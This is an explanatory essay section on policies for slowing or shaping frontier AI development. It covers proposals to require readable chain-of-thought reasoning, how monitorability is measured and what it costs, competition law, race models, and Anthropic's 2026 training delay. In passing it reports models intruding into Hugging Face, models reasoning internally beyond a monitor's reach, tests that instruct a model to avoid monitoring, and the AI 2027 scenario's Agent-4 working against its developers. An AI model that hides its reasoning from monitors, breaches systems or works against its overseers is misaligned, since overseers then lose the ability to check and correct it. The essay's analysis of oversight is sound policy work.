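On 23 November, at a summit in Barbados, UN Secretary-General António Guterres asked countries to develop a framework for managing AI risks within a year, with independent oversight. Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026) also reported that participants wanted an international initiative to keep the most advanced models under human control. Guterres suggested starting with safety measures, a testing regime and basic requirements for oversight, according to The Express Tribune's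 *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year* (2026). Such a framework could eventually require a particular design, but his proposal does not. A year might be enough to agree on how to test models, but probably not on which ones to forbid. The US and the Soviet Union negotiated the START treaty on nuclear weapons for nine years, with interruptions.

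## An industry standard for readable reasoning

Competing developers could agree on a restriction without waiting for a law or a treaty. For example, they could promise to build only models whose reasoning people can read, and give up designs that reason in internal numbers even where those perform better. Agents would stay on the market, so this should be a far smaller sacrifice than limiting AI to tools.

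Readable reasoning lets people or other AI systems check what a model is planning, though it doesn't make the model safe. According to Davies and Bearman's *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026), OpenAI believes such checks would probably have caught its models' intrusion into Hugging Face if the checks had been running.

### Written and internal reasoning

A language model produces text roughly a word at a time. Before each word, it performs a fixed series of calculations, which is too short to solve a hard problem. Hashim (2026), in *What’s neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?*, explains that models therefore use a scratchpad, where they write down an intermediate result, read it back and continue from there. These notes are called the chain of thought. To multiply 47 by 36, a model might write that 47 × 30 is 1,410 and 47 × 6 is 282, then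 add them to get 1,692.

A model with internal reasoning can work without writing the notes. It feeds the numbers it has calculated back into itself, or runs them through the same layers several times, before it produces the next word. It could also arrive at 1,692, but the intermediate results would be among thousands of numbers that nobody can easily interpret.

Those numbers can hold much more information than words. A piece of text chosen from 100,000 possibilities carries at most about 17 bits. A list of 4,000 16-bit numbers can hold 64,000 bits, although a model would use only part of this capacity. Davies and Bearman think developers may have a competitive incentive to remove the bottleneck.

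Some designs write notes and also repeat some of their internal calculations, so they can do more without the notes. According to press reports, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra works this way, but OpenAI has not categorically confirmed it.

### What researchers asked developers to do

In July 2025, researchers from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Meta and other organisations published a joint position paper, *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni et al., 2025). They argued that models with the usual design need written notes as working memory for sufficiently hard tasks. People can normally understand these notes because the models learned to write from human text. Many of the most dangerous things an AI could do, such as secretly copying itself to another computer, probably require this kind of extended reasoning.

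Korbak and colleagues warned that new designs could end this advantage. They asked developers to create standard tests of how well a monitor can follow a model's reasoning, publish the results with each model, and consider them when deciding whether to train or release it. They also said that a developer releasing a model without readable reasoning should document why it chose that design.

The researchers asked for readability to be measured but did not promise to preserve it. The paper accepts that a developer might reasonably give up a little readability for a large improvement in safety. It also warns that a firm commitment to today's form of written reasoning could rule out better safety methods. The researchers signed as individuals, so the paper did not bind their employers.

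### The measured cost

OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025), published in December 2025, estimated part of the cost. OpenAI trained a family of models of different sizes, the largest with roughly 100 times as much initial training computation as the smallest. All of them then practised on the same maths, science and coding tasks. OpenAI let each model reason for different lengths of time and measured two things:

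- Capability was the average share of problems the model solved on three standard tests of science, maths and programming.
- Monitorability was how well another AI could work out facts about the model's behaviour, such as whether it had cheated on a coding task. OpenAI used 13 evaluations with 24 test environments.

The monitorability score multiplies the share of real cases that the monitor catches by the share of innocent cases that it clears. A monitor that catches 80 percent of real cases and clears 90 percent of innocent ones scores 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72. A monitor that flags everything scores zero because it clears no innocent cases.

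OpenAI found that a small model that reasons for longer can match a large model that reasons only briefly, and is easier to monitor. But it needs more computation to answer each question, which OpenAI calls a monitorability tax. Suppose the large model uses 10 units of computation per word and writes 100 words of notes, or 1,000 units in total. A smaller model uses 2 units per word but needs 1,000 words, so it uses 2,000 units. By Leike's measure, the tax is 100 percent. If the smaller model writes five times as fast, the customer also waits twice as long. (These figures are invented, and OpenAI did not include waiting time in its comparison.)

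The developer could instead use the extra 1,000 units to let the large model reason for longer. The large model would then be slightly more capable than the small one, so at equal computation the tax is a loss of capability. OpenAI describes this loss as small, but its announcement gives no figure.

The result is encouraging but limited. OpenAI trained each model only once, and the medium-sized one did not fit the trend. The capability tests also resembled the tasks the models were trained on, so the tax might differ for other work.

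More importantly, the experiment compared ordinary models of different sizes, so it can't show what a developer would lose by giving up a better design with internal reasoning. To find out, a developer would have to train comparable models with both designs, and no leading developer seems to have published such a comparison at full scale.

### Why the cost is likely to rise

Keeping reasoning readable was only a small disadvantage while models could hardly solve anything difficult without writing out their working, but they are quickly getting better at doing so. In tests by the UK's AISI, GPT-6 Astra solved maths problems without written working that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. The best earlier model managed only problems that would take about 6 minutes, according to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026).

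*Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon*, which used a wider range of tasks, put the time horizon at probably 15 to 40 minutes. The estimate is rough because Astra solved almost everything in the test. The same researchers had predicted, from data up to April 2026, that models might pass 7 minutes by 2028 and reach 30 minutes by the end of the decade. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, a technical report from AISI (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill et al., 2026), likewise found that some properties that make models monitorable were weakening faster than expected.

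New designs are only one cause. In an OpenAI study, *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, Wang, Low and colleagues (2026) found that models also reason better without notes when their initial training makes them better at predicting text. Researchers measure how well a model predicts text by its perplexity, where lower is better. A perplexity of 10 means the model is as uncertain about the next piece of text as if it were choosing among 10 equally likely ones. *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* (draganover, 2026) collects more evidence of the same relationship and calls on all leading developers to publish their own data on it.

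These findings suggest that the restriction will waste more computation and time as models improve. A model that can solve a problem internally doesn't need to write 2,000 words of notes first, and better models will be able to do this for more of the work customers pay for.

The findings also make it harder to decide what to restrict. A ban on internal-reasoning designs would still let developers improve ordinary models, which would also gradually rely less on their notes. A strict limit on what models may do without notes would cover both kinds of model. But better initial training makes models more capable in general, so such a limit could hold back a model's overall capabilities, which is a much heavier alignment tax.

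Further training might reduce the disadvantage. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (Bakker and Anwar, 2026) describes a method that rewards a model for writing notes that are informative about its answer. The method improved monitorability in all three test models whose notes had become less useful. But none of the three had lost readability because of a new internal-reasoning design, so the method may not help where the restriction matters most.

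### No rule requires readable reasoning yet

As of early December 2026, no developer commitment, code of practice or standards body appears to require readable reasoning. Existing measures deal with reporting. *Astra appears to think without showing its work* (Constantin, 2026) notes that under the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, developers report on monitorability to the European Commission's AI Office. The code is voluntary, and a developer can report that its model's reasoning is hard to read and still sell the model.

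*Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026), from the UK's AISI, states that the institute hopes to develop best practice with developers and does not want to impose requirements on them. This best practice could later become the basis for formal standards.

Davies and Bearman checked what OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind disclose about five indicators of monitorability. Each indicator had been reported by at least one of the three developers, but none had reported all five, and differences in their methods made the results hard to compare.

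The release of GPT-6 Astra showed how little reporting can do by itself. OpenAI released the model despite announcing in September that it was substantially less monitorable than its predecessors. It also included an independent review by AISI, which The Stack reported had reached the same conclusion. In doing so, OpenAI did much of what the 2025 paper had asked for. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had co-written that paper and warned against a race towards models that nobody can monitor.

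OpenAI argued that Astra was less likely than the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol to violate security and safety restrictions, and that the worrying results came largely from tests that instructed the model to avoid monitoring. A developer can therefore believe that a model with less readable reasoning is safer overall. A standard for readable reasoning would have to specify whether good behaviour in other tests can make up for a loss of readability.

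### What a standard would need

Developers would first have to agree on a threshold. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025), by researchers at Google DeepMind, proposes scores for how easily people can understand the notes and how much of the necessary reasoning they contain. Any generally capable language model can calculate these scores with little compute. Davies and Bearman suggest a scale from 0 (unintelligible) to 4 (easy to follow), and also want to know how much the notes help a monitor. If a monitor catches 60 of 100 harmful actions without the notes and 90 with them, the notes raise its detection rate by 30 percentage points.

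None of these measures has an agreed pass mark. Limiting the difficulty of problems that a model can solve without notes would be closer to the restriction itself. A limit of 10 minutes would probably exclude Astra, while a limit of two hours would allow it and leave room for further progress. The right limit depends on how much reasoning the most dangerous actions require, which nobody knows. As in aircraft software, the standard could be stricter where a failure would do more harm.

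Outsiders would also need to be able to run the test. In April 2026 OpenAI released part of its test suite for other developers to use, although some of the tests rely on private data. Access to the notes is a bigger problem. According to *Beyond Training* (2026), OpenAI gives customers only summaries of its models' reasoning, and Anthropic's most capable models leave the reasoning out by default. Developers have a good reason to withhold the full notes, because rivals could use them to train their own models.

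Davies and Bearman would therefore give access only to qualified outsiders, such as governments and accredited researchers. These outsiders would also see enough of a model's design to check whether it reasons in other ways. Several developers set a precedent by giving the evaluator METR access to their models' full notes for a pilot study. Models that anyone can download are easier to check, because outsiders can run them and inspect their design without the developer's permission.

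Finally, the standard would need a way to deal with developers who break it. In the earlier example of two developers, each gained 50 by quietly breaking a common standard. Publishing test results makes a breach harder to hide, but rivals might learn of it only when the new model comes out. If they need six months to train a similar model, the developer that broke the standard has six months to win their customers. Developers could shorten this advantage by showing their designs to an independent body before training.

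A developer could also promise to keep its models' reasoning readable for as long as its main rivals did the same. This would keep it from being the only one at a competitive disadvantage, but a single violation could end the arrangement. An arrangement enforced by penalties would be more stable. For instance, large customers could write the standard into their contracts and demand compensation for violations.

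### Agreements between rivals

Competition law limits what developers can agree on, because a promise not to use a better design can look like a promise to sell worse products. In the United States, the Sherman Act prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts condemn price fixing without considering its benefits, but they usually weigh a technical standard's harm to competition against its benefits.

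Safety is a weaker defence than it may seem. In 1978 the US Supreme Court ruled against an engineering society that banned competitive bidding among its members. The society argued that low bids would lead to dangerous work, but the Court did not accept that competition itself was unreasonable. Developers who argue that they must stop a dangerous race might fail for the same reason. They would probably do better to argue that the standard improves their products by letting customers check and compare them.

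The procedure for writing the standard matters too. In 1988 the Supreme Court upheld a verdict against a steel company that had helped pack a standards meeting with its supporters to keep plastic pipes for electrical wiring out of an influential safety code. A start-up whose main advantage was internal reasoning might bring a similar case if its larger rivals wrote the standard to exclude it.

The European Union's ban on anticompetitive agreements expressly covers those that limit technical development. In 2021 the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW a total of €875 million because they had agreed with Daimler not to compete on cleaning exhaust gases better than the law required. A standard for readable reasoning would instead aim to make AI safer, which should help its legal case. EU law can exempt an agreement if the companies prove that it brings technical or economic progress,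 gives consumers a fair share of the benefit, restricts no more than necessary and leaves enough competition.

The Commission's guidelines favor standards that are open to everyone, transparent and voluntary. But a voluntary standard gives developers little protection against rivals who ignore it. If developers added penalties or jointly refused to deal with violators, the standard would work better but carry a greater legal risk.

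A law could remove most of this risk by requiring readable reasoning from every developer, and developers are generally free to lobby together for such a law. Each developer can also decide on its own to keep its models' reasoning readable, as the leading developer does in one ending of the AI 2027 scenario, but it then accepts a disadvantage that its competitors don't.

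## A leading developer that spends its lead on safety

A developer with a large enough lead can accept the competitive disadvantage of a safer design without falling behind. If its nearest rival needs eight months to match its best system, the developer could spend six months on a slower, safer design and still release it first. If the rival needed only two months, the same choice would put the developer four months behind.

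A leading developer doesn't need a legislature or its competitors to agree before it uses its lead for safety, so this could happen sooner than a law or a treaty. But the approach depends on how long the lead is, and on whether the developer chooses safety over getting further ahead.

### How competition reduces safety

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models this choice mathematically. Several teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a fixed capability c and chooses a level of safety s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest score, c − s, wins. Its AI works as intended with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

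Success is worth 1 to the winner, and a disaster is worth 0 to everyone. If a rival succeeds, a team gets 1 − e, where e is its enmity towards the rival. Teams with an enmity of 0 don't mind who wins, while teams with an enmity of 1 consider a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

If all teams know each other's capabilities, the most capable team wins and chooses a safety level of

s = Δ / e

where Δ is its lead in capability over the second team. If Δ is larger than e, the leader can afford complete safety.

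For example, a leader that is 0.2 ahead of a rival with an enmity of 0.5 chooses a safety level of 0.4, so the probability of a disaster is 60 percent. If the rival lets the leader win, its expected payoff is 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2. Overtaking would require a safety level just below 0.2, which would also give it about 0.2, so it gains nothing. But if the leader chose a safety level of 0.6, the rival would expect 0.3 from losing and almost 0.4 from overtaking with a safety level just below 0.4, so it would overtake and the leader would lose the race.

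With the same lead of 0.2, an enmity of 1 would reduce the leader's safety level to 0.2, and an enmity of 0.2 would let it take every precaution. A leader can therefore take more precautions with the same lead if it lowers enmity by giving rivals a share of the benefits. Armstrong and colleagues also suggest joint projects and shared discoveries.

### More rivals and more information

In the model, each team's capability is a random number between 0 and µ. For µ = 1, the formulas give these probabilities of a disaster:

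| Each team knows | 2 teams, enmity 1 | 2 teams, enmity 0.5 | 5 teams, enmity 1 | 5 teams, enmity 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No team's capability | 50% | 0% | 80% | 60% |
| Only its own | 67% | 56% | 83% | 72% |
| Every team's | 67% | 42% | 83% | 67% |

More teams make the race more dangerous here because the leader is usually less far ahead. Its average lead is µ/(n + 1) for n teams, or µ/3 with two teams and µ/6 with five. An exception is when µ is high and teams know only their own capability, because then only weak teams take risks, and a weak team is less likely to win when it has more rivals.

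A race is safer when the teams don't know how close it is. Each team then has to weigh the slightly better chance of winning it gets by cutting precautions against the risk of causing a disaster when it would have won anyway. A leader that can see a rival just behind it gives up almost all its precautions. Public rankings of AI models could therefore do some harm. But developers also need information about each other to trust an agreement, and an agreement could allow all of them to be more careful than they would be without one.

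The number µ measures how much skill matters compared with cutting corners. When µ is close to 0, teams take no precautions. An uncompetitive design creates a similar situation, because developers gain more by abandoning it than from any realistic advantage in skill. Research that reduces the alignment tax makes skill matter more by comparison.

The percentages are not forecasts, because the model has only one race and one winner. Real developers can earn billions in second place, so a real leader has less to lose by falling behind. But developers also release new AI systems every few months, so a leader has to defend its lead repeatedly.

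### When regulating a race helps

A race does not always warrant regulation. *To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) models two developers who must complete a fixed number of steps to win a prize. An unsafe developer works v times as fast as a safe one, but with probability p it suffers a disaster and loses everything it has gained. If both finish together, they share the prize. Over time, developers copy the strategies that earn the most.

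If the prize is large and close, two thresholds decide the outcome:

- Developers earn more if they are all safe than if they are all unsafe when p is above 1 − 1/v.
- They tend to choose safety without regulation only when p is above 1 − 1/(3v).

For an unsafe developer that is 1.5 times as fast, the thresholds are 33 and 78 percent. If the risk is 60 percent and a safe developer's win without a rival is worth 1, two safe developers get 0.5 each. An unsafe developer racing a safe one gets 1.5 × 0.4 = 0.6, because it wins sooner but keeps the prize only 40 percent of the time, and the safe one gets nothing. Two unsafe developers get 0.3 each. As in the earlier example of two developers, each does better by being unsafe whatever the other does, but both then get less than if both were safe, so regulation would help them.

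At a risk of 20 percent, two unsafe developers would get 0.6 each, so a rule that forced them to be safe would lower each one's payoff by 0.1. Han and colleagues call this the innovation zone. Above 78 percent, the risk is high enough that developers are careful anyway, so regulation has no effect.

A smaller alignment tax can widen the range in which developers need regulation. If an unsafe developer is only 1.1 times as fast, the thresholds are 9 and 70 percent. Safety slows developers less in this case, but a slight advantage in speed is still enough to win the whole prize.

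Han and colleagues assume that the developers start level. If the safe developer starts ahead, it can still beat an unsafe rival that is 1.5 times as fast, provided it has already done more than a third of the work. If the whole project would take the safe developer two years, it needs a lead of more than eight months. Against a rival that is 1.1 times as fast, it needs only about two months. A realistic lead may therefore be enough to offset a mild restriction, but not a severe one.

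The innovation zone is a poor guide to catastrophic risks because the model includes only the developers' gains and losses. The main results don't change if a disaster also hurts the other developer, but the model leaves out harm to the public. People outside the industry would be unlikely to accept a 20 percent risk of catastrophe so that two companies could finish sooner.

Safe developers usually do better when the prize is far away, because the income from each step then matters more than winning. Some developers in the model start out safe and then copy their rival's last move. Copying can protect them in a long race when outsiders rarely detect unsafe work, but it does not change the thresholds in a short race. A promise to keep a safer design for as long as rivals do would therefore become less reliable as developers approached a decisive advance.

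Regulators may not know whether a technology is in the innovation zone. *Understanding Emergent Behaviours in Multi-Agent Systems with Evolutionary Game Theory* (Han, 2022) describes a possible solution from later work, which is to penalize only developers who break a voluntary commitment. Penalties for all unsafe development also suppressed useful risk-taking, but the narrower penalties largely avoided this. Someone has to enforce the penalties, and developers need a reason to make the commitment.

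### A leader that changes its design

AI 2027, a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland and three co-authors published in April 2025, imagines a leading developer that switches to a safer design. OpenBrain, an American company, has built Agent-4, an AI that does much of the company's research and that reasons in a form people cannot read. Researchers find evidence that Agent-4 is working against them. OpenBrain's Chinese rival, DeepCent, is about two months behind.

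In one of the story's two endings, OpenBrain keeps going and humanity loses control of AI. In the other, the "slowdown" ending, the committee in charge votes to slow down. OpenBrain restricts Agent-4, then shuts it down and returns to an older model. Outside experts help OpenBrain build a new series of AIs that reason in readable English, starting with Safer-1. Safer-1 is less capable than Agent-4, but its successors become far more intelligent than people and stay under human control.

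This uses up much of OpenBrain's lead. The US government compensates by giving it most of the computing power of other American AI companies, which raises OpenBrain's share of the world's AI computing power from 20 to 50 percent. So even in the story, the alignment tax does not come entirely out of the leader's own lead.

The ending depends on several assumptions:

- Researchers notice the problem while they can still shut Agent-4 down.
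- A small committee is willing to slow down with a rival only two months behind.
- The government can take computing power away from OpenBrain's competitors and does so within weeks.
- AIs with readable reasoning can become superhuman quickly.
- Researchers learn how to align those AIs in a matter of months.
- OpenBrain's extra computing power is enough to stop DeepCent from winning.

Kokotajlo and his co-authors consider their technical assumptions optimistic and do not endorse many of the actions in this ending. The scenario is useful because it shows how much has to go right besides the choice of design.

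### The lead in November 2026

Epoch AI's Epoch Capabilities Index combines the results of many tests into one score. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 on 9 November 2026, and it scored 174, beating the record of 169 held by OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, *The Epoch Brief*, 2026). By 17 November, when Hong published the test of real work tasks, OpenAI's new GPT-6.2 Astra was roughly level with Fable 5.2, so Anthropic's clear lead among released models had lasted eight days.

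Since September 2024, the best score has risen by about 14 points a year, so a design that scores 5 points lower would set a developer back about 4.3 months. On 9 November, such a design would have erased Anthropic's entire lead over GPT-6 Astra. Eight days later, it would have left Anthropic about four months behind OpenAI.

Nobody has measured how many points an oracle, a gatekeeper or a tool would lose. The index might also underestimate the loss, because an oracle could match an agent's score and still lose customers.

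The scores are not precise enough to show a small lead reliably. In *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, Lee gave GPT-6 Astra a score of 166 and Claude Fable 5.1 a score of 164. Astra's score later rose to 169. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in an earlier issue of *The Epoch Brief*, reported that Fable 5.1 had reached 166 by October, level with Google's Gemini 4 Argon. These changes of two or three points equal about two months of progress at the usual rate. Epoch now also estimates how likely one model is to be better than another. In November it gave GPT-6 Astra a 72 percent chance of being more capable than Claude Opus 5.5, so even the leading developer could not be sure it was ahead.

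The leader also differs by field. In Lee's comparison, GPT-6 Astra led in mathematics, but Fable 5.1 led in software engineering, 167 to 164. A company that earned most of its money from programmers would have looked at the software engineering scores before giving up any performance.

Leads over Chinese developers are longer. StanislavKrym (2026), in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, quotes Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, as estimating that leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, found a similar gap in cybersecurity, where the best model that anyone could download, Z.ai's GLM-5.3, scored about as well as the best closed models had six to seven months earlier.

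A design that lowers a model's score by 5 points would use up about four months of a 6 to 12 month lead. If American developers all adopted it together, they would still be roughly two to eight months ahead of China. A design that lowers the score by 20 points would set them back 17 months, more than the whole lead. These figures are for released models, and a developer may have a longer lead with models it has not released.

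### Anthropic's delay

On 30 November 2026, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks. Pretraining is the initial stage in which a model learns from large amounts of data. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that Anthropic wanted time to protect the model's weights, the numbers that make it work, and to improve its alignment. Amodei said no security incident had prompted the decision. *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026) reports that he might extend the delay if he is not satisfied with progress by January.

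Better security also protects the lead, because a rival that steals the model's weights catches up at once.

Anthropic also paused the general release of new frontier models so that its safety measures could keep up, according to *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026). As an experiment, it will wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it for research into more capable models. The wait is meant as a small step towards preventing full recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build ever better successors without human involvement.

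Amodei called six weeks very substantial in a race this close. At the usual rate of progress, six weeks is worth about 1.6 points on Epoch's index. But Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, reported that the delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, according to a model by the AI Futures Project. Lifland thinks this estimate is slightly too low. Both judgements can be right, because a new product that arrives six weeks late can lose customers, but Anthropic's other research continued during the delay, so its knowledge of how to build powerful AI hardly fell behind.

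Outsiders also can't easily tell how much Anthropic gave up. One commenter on StanislavKrym's post asked whether the company might have just finished pretraining a model and planned to spend the next weeks on later stages of training anyway. Another replied that a false announcement would probably lead someone to blow the whistle. The independent evaluators who work inside Anthropic with access similar to employees' might settle this, if the company lets them publish their findings.

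### Why a leader might not stop

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei rejects a complete pause because he does not want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first. He also believes a leading company can improve the whole industry. For instance, he asks new employees to tell the companies they turned down which responsible practice made them choose Anthropic. Other companies then become more interested in that practice.

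Amodei admits that staying ahead also speeds up AI development. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, considers this a bad trade. A leader encourages its rivals to copy its safety practices but also to race towards superintelligence, and Mowshowitz thinks even Anthropic's practices are far from adequate. Amodei himself says that a company that isn't in the lead can still set an example, though less effectively.

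A commenter called RogerDearnaley defended Anthropic's position with rough numbers. If the chance of a good outcome is 80 percent when Anthropic builds advanced AI first and 60 percent when a rival does, Anthropic would lower that chance by stopping alone.

The same numbers can justify a delay. Suppose Anthropic would certainly finish first if it didn't delay, and that delaying would raise its chance of a good outcome from 80 to 90 percent. If the delay gave a rival a 20 percent chance of overtaking, the overall chance of a good outcome would be 0.8 × 90 + 0.2 × 60 = 84 percent. The delay would be worthwhile as long as the rival's chance of overtaking was below one in three, and a longer lead keeps that chance low.

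But every developer can believe it is the careful one. If OpenAI and Anthropic each put their own chance of building AI safely at 80 percent and the other's at 60, neither will stop, and each will be afraid to delay for long.

Lifland objects that any American lead over China would be far too short, because researchers would need many years to make superintelligence very safe. Lifland therefore thinks the US should pause its AI research as soon as possible and try to negotiate a slowdown with China. If the negotiations failed and China was determined to race, American developers should continue as slowly as they could without losing. Under this plan, a developer's lead would mainly give the US time to reach an agreement.

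### A waiting period for every developer

Amodei also wants a law that would make all frontier developers slow down. After training a model with significantly greater capabilities, a developer would have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using it to make later models more capable. A government agency could extend the wait substantially.

Here is how a wait would slow progress. Suppose a new model makes researchers 1.5 times as productive. If they have to work with the old model for 60 days, they achieve what would take 40 days with the new one, so they lose 20 days. Each later model brings another wait, and the losses add up. This is why the AI Futures Project expects waiting periods to have a larger effect than a single late training run. Its model gives these median delays, which are very uncertain:

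| Waiting period | Delay until AI can fully automate AI research | Delay until AI can do nearly all white-collar work |
|---|---|---|
| 14 days | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |
| 60 to 90 days | About 2 months | 3.5 to 5 months |

The estimate for the longer wait generously assumes that the wait starts in January 2027 and applies to every small improvement in a model. Lifland supports the wait but would make it longer.

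Many people in the industry want the government to help developers slow down. In July 2026, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed an open letter, Pacing the Frontier, asking the US government to support international work on ways to control the pace of automated AI development. Leaders of other companies also called for limits around the time of Amodei's November essay, and OpenAI's leaders said developers should prove their safety measures work before building more intelligent systems, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft leaders call for limits* (2026).

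David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called Amodei's plan regulatory capture, meaning that companies use regulation to protect themselves from competitors. In September he had already told developers to slow down on their own if they wanted to, without asking for anything in return. He preferred product liability to a system of government approval, according to Constantin's *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down* (2026). In CBS News' *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe* (2026), he said that fear of AI was "becoming a panic".

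Whether the waiting period would protect the leaders depends on who has to wait. If it applied only to models better than any other, competitors could catch up while the leader waited. If every developer had to wait after each improvement to its own models, a company in second place would find it harder to catch up. Mandatory tests and audits would also cost a start-up a larger share of its income than they would cost a leading developer.

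Sacks's alternative, slowing down voluntarily, faces the problem that both race models describe. Liability is limited by what a developer can pay. Amodei wants to keep existing liability and add regulation.

### Delaying a model or changing its design

None of Anthropic's measures replaces agents with oracles or tools, or puts them behind a gatekeeper. When the delay ends, Anthropic can train and sell the same kind of system as before. A delay reduces a developer's lead once, whereas a developer that sells a less capable design loses customers for as long as its rivals sell unrestricted systems.

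A design's competitive disadvantage can also grow over time. Suppose a developer is 5 points ahead on Epoch's index when it adopts a restriction. The restriction doesn't lower its score at first, but slows its progress from 14 points a year to 10. A rival that continues to gain 14 points a year draws level after 15 months. The developer must then improve the design, persuade others to adopt it or give it up.

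Delays can still help a safer design. Developers could use the time to run the missing full-scale comparison between readable and internal reasoning. A law could also vary the waiting period by design. If a model with readable reasoning had to wait 60 days and other models 90, the 30-day difference would be worth at most about 1.2 points on the index. That might persuade a developer to accept a design that scores 1 point lower, but not one that scores 5 points lower.
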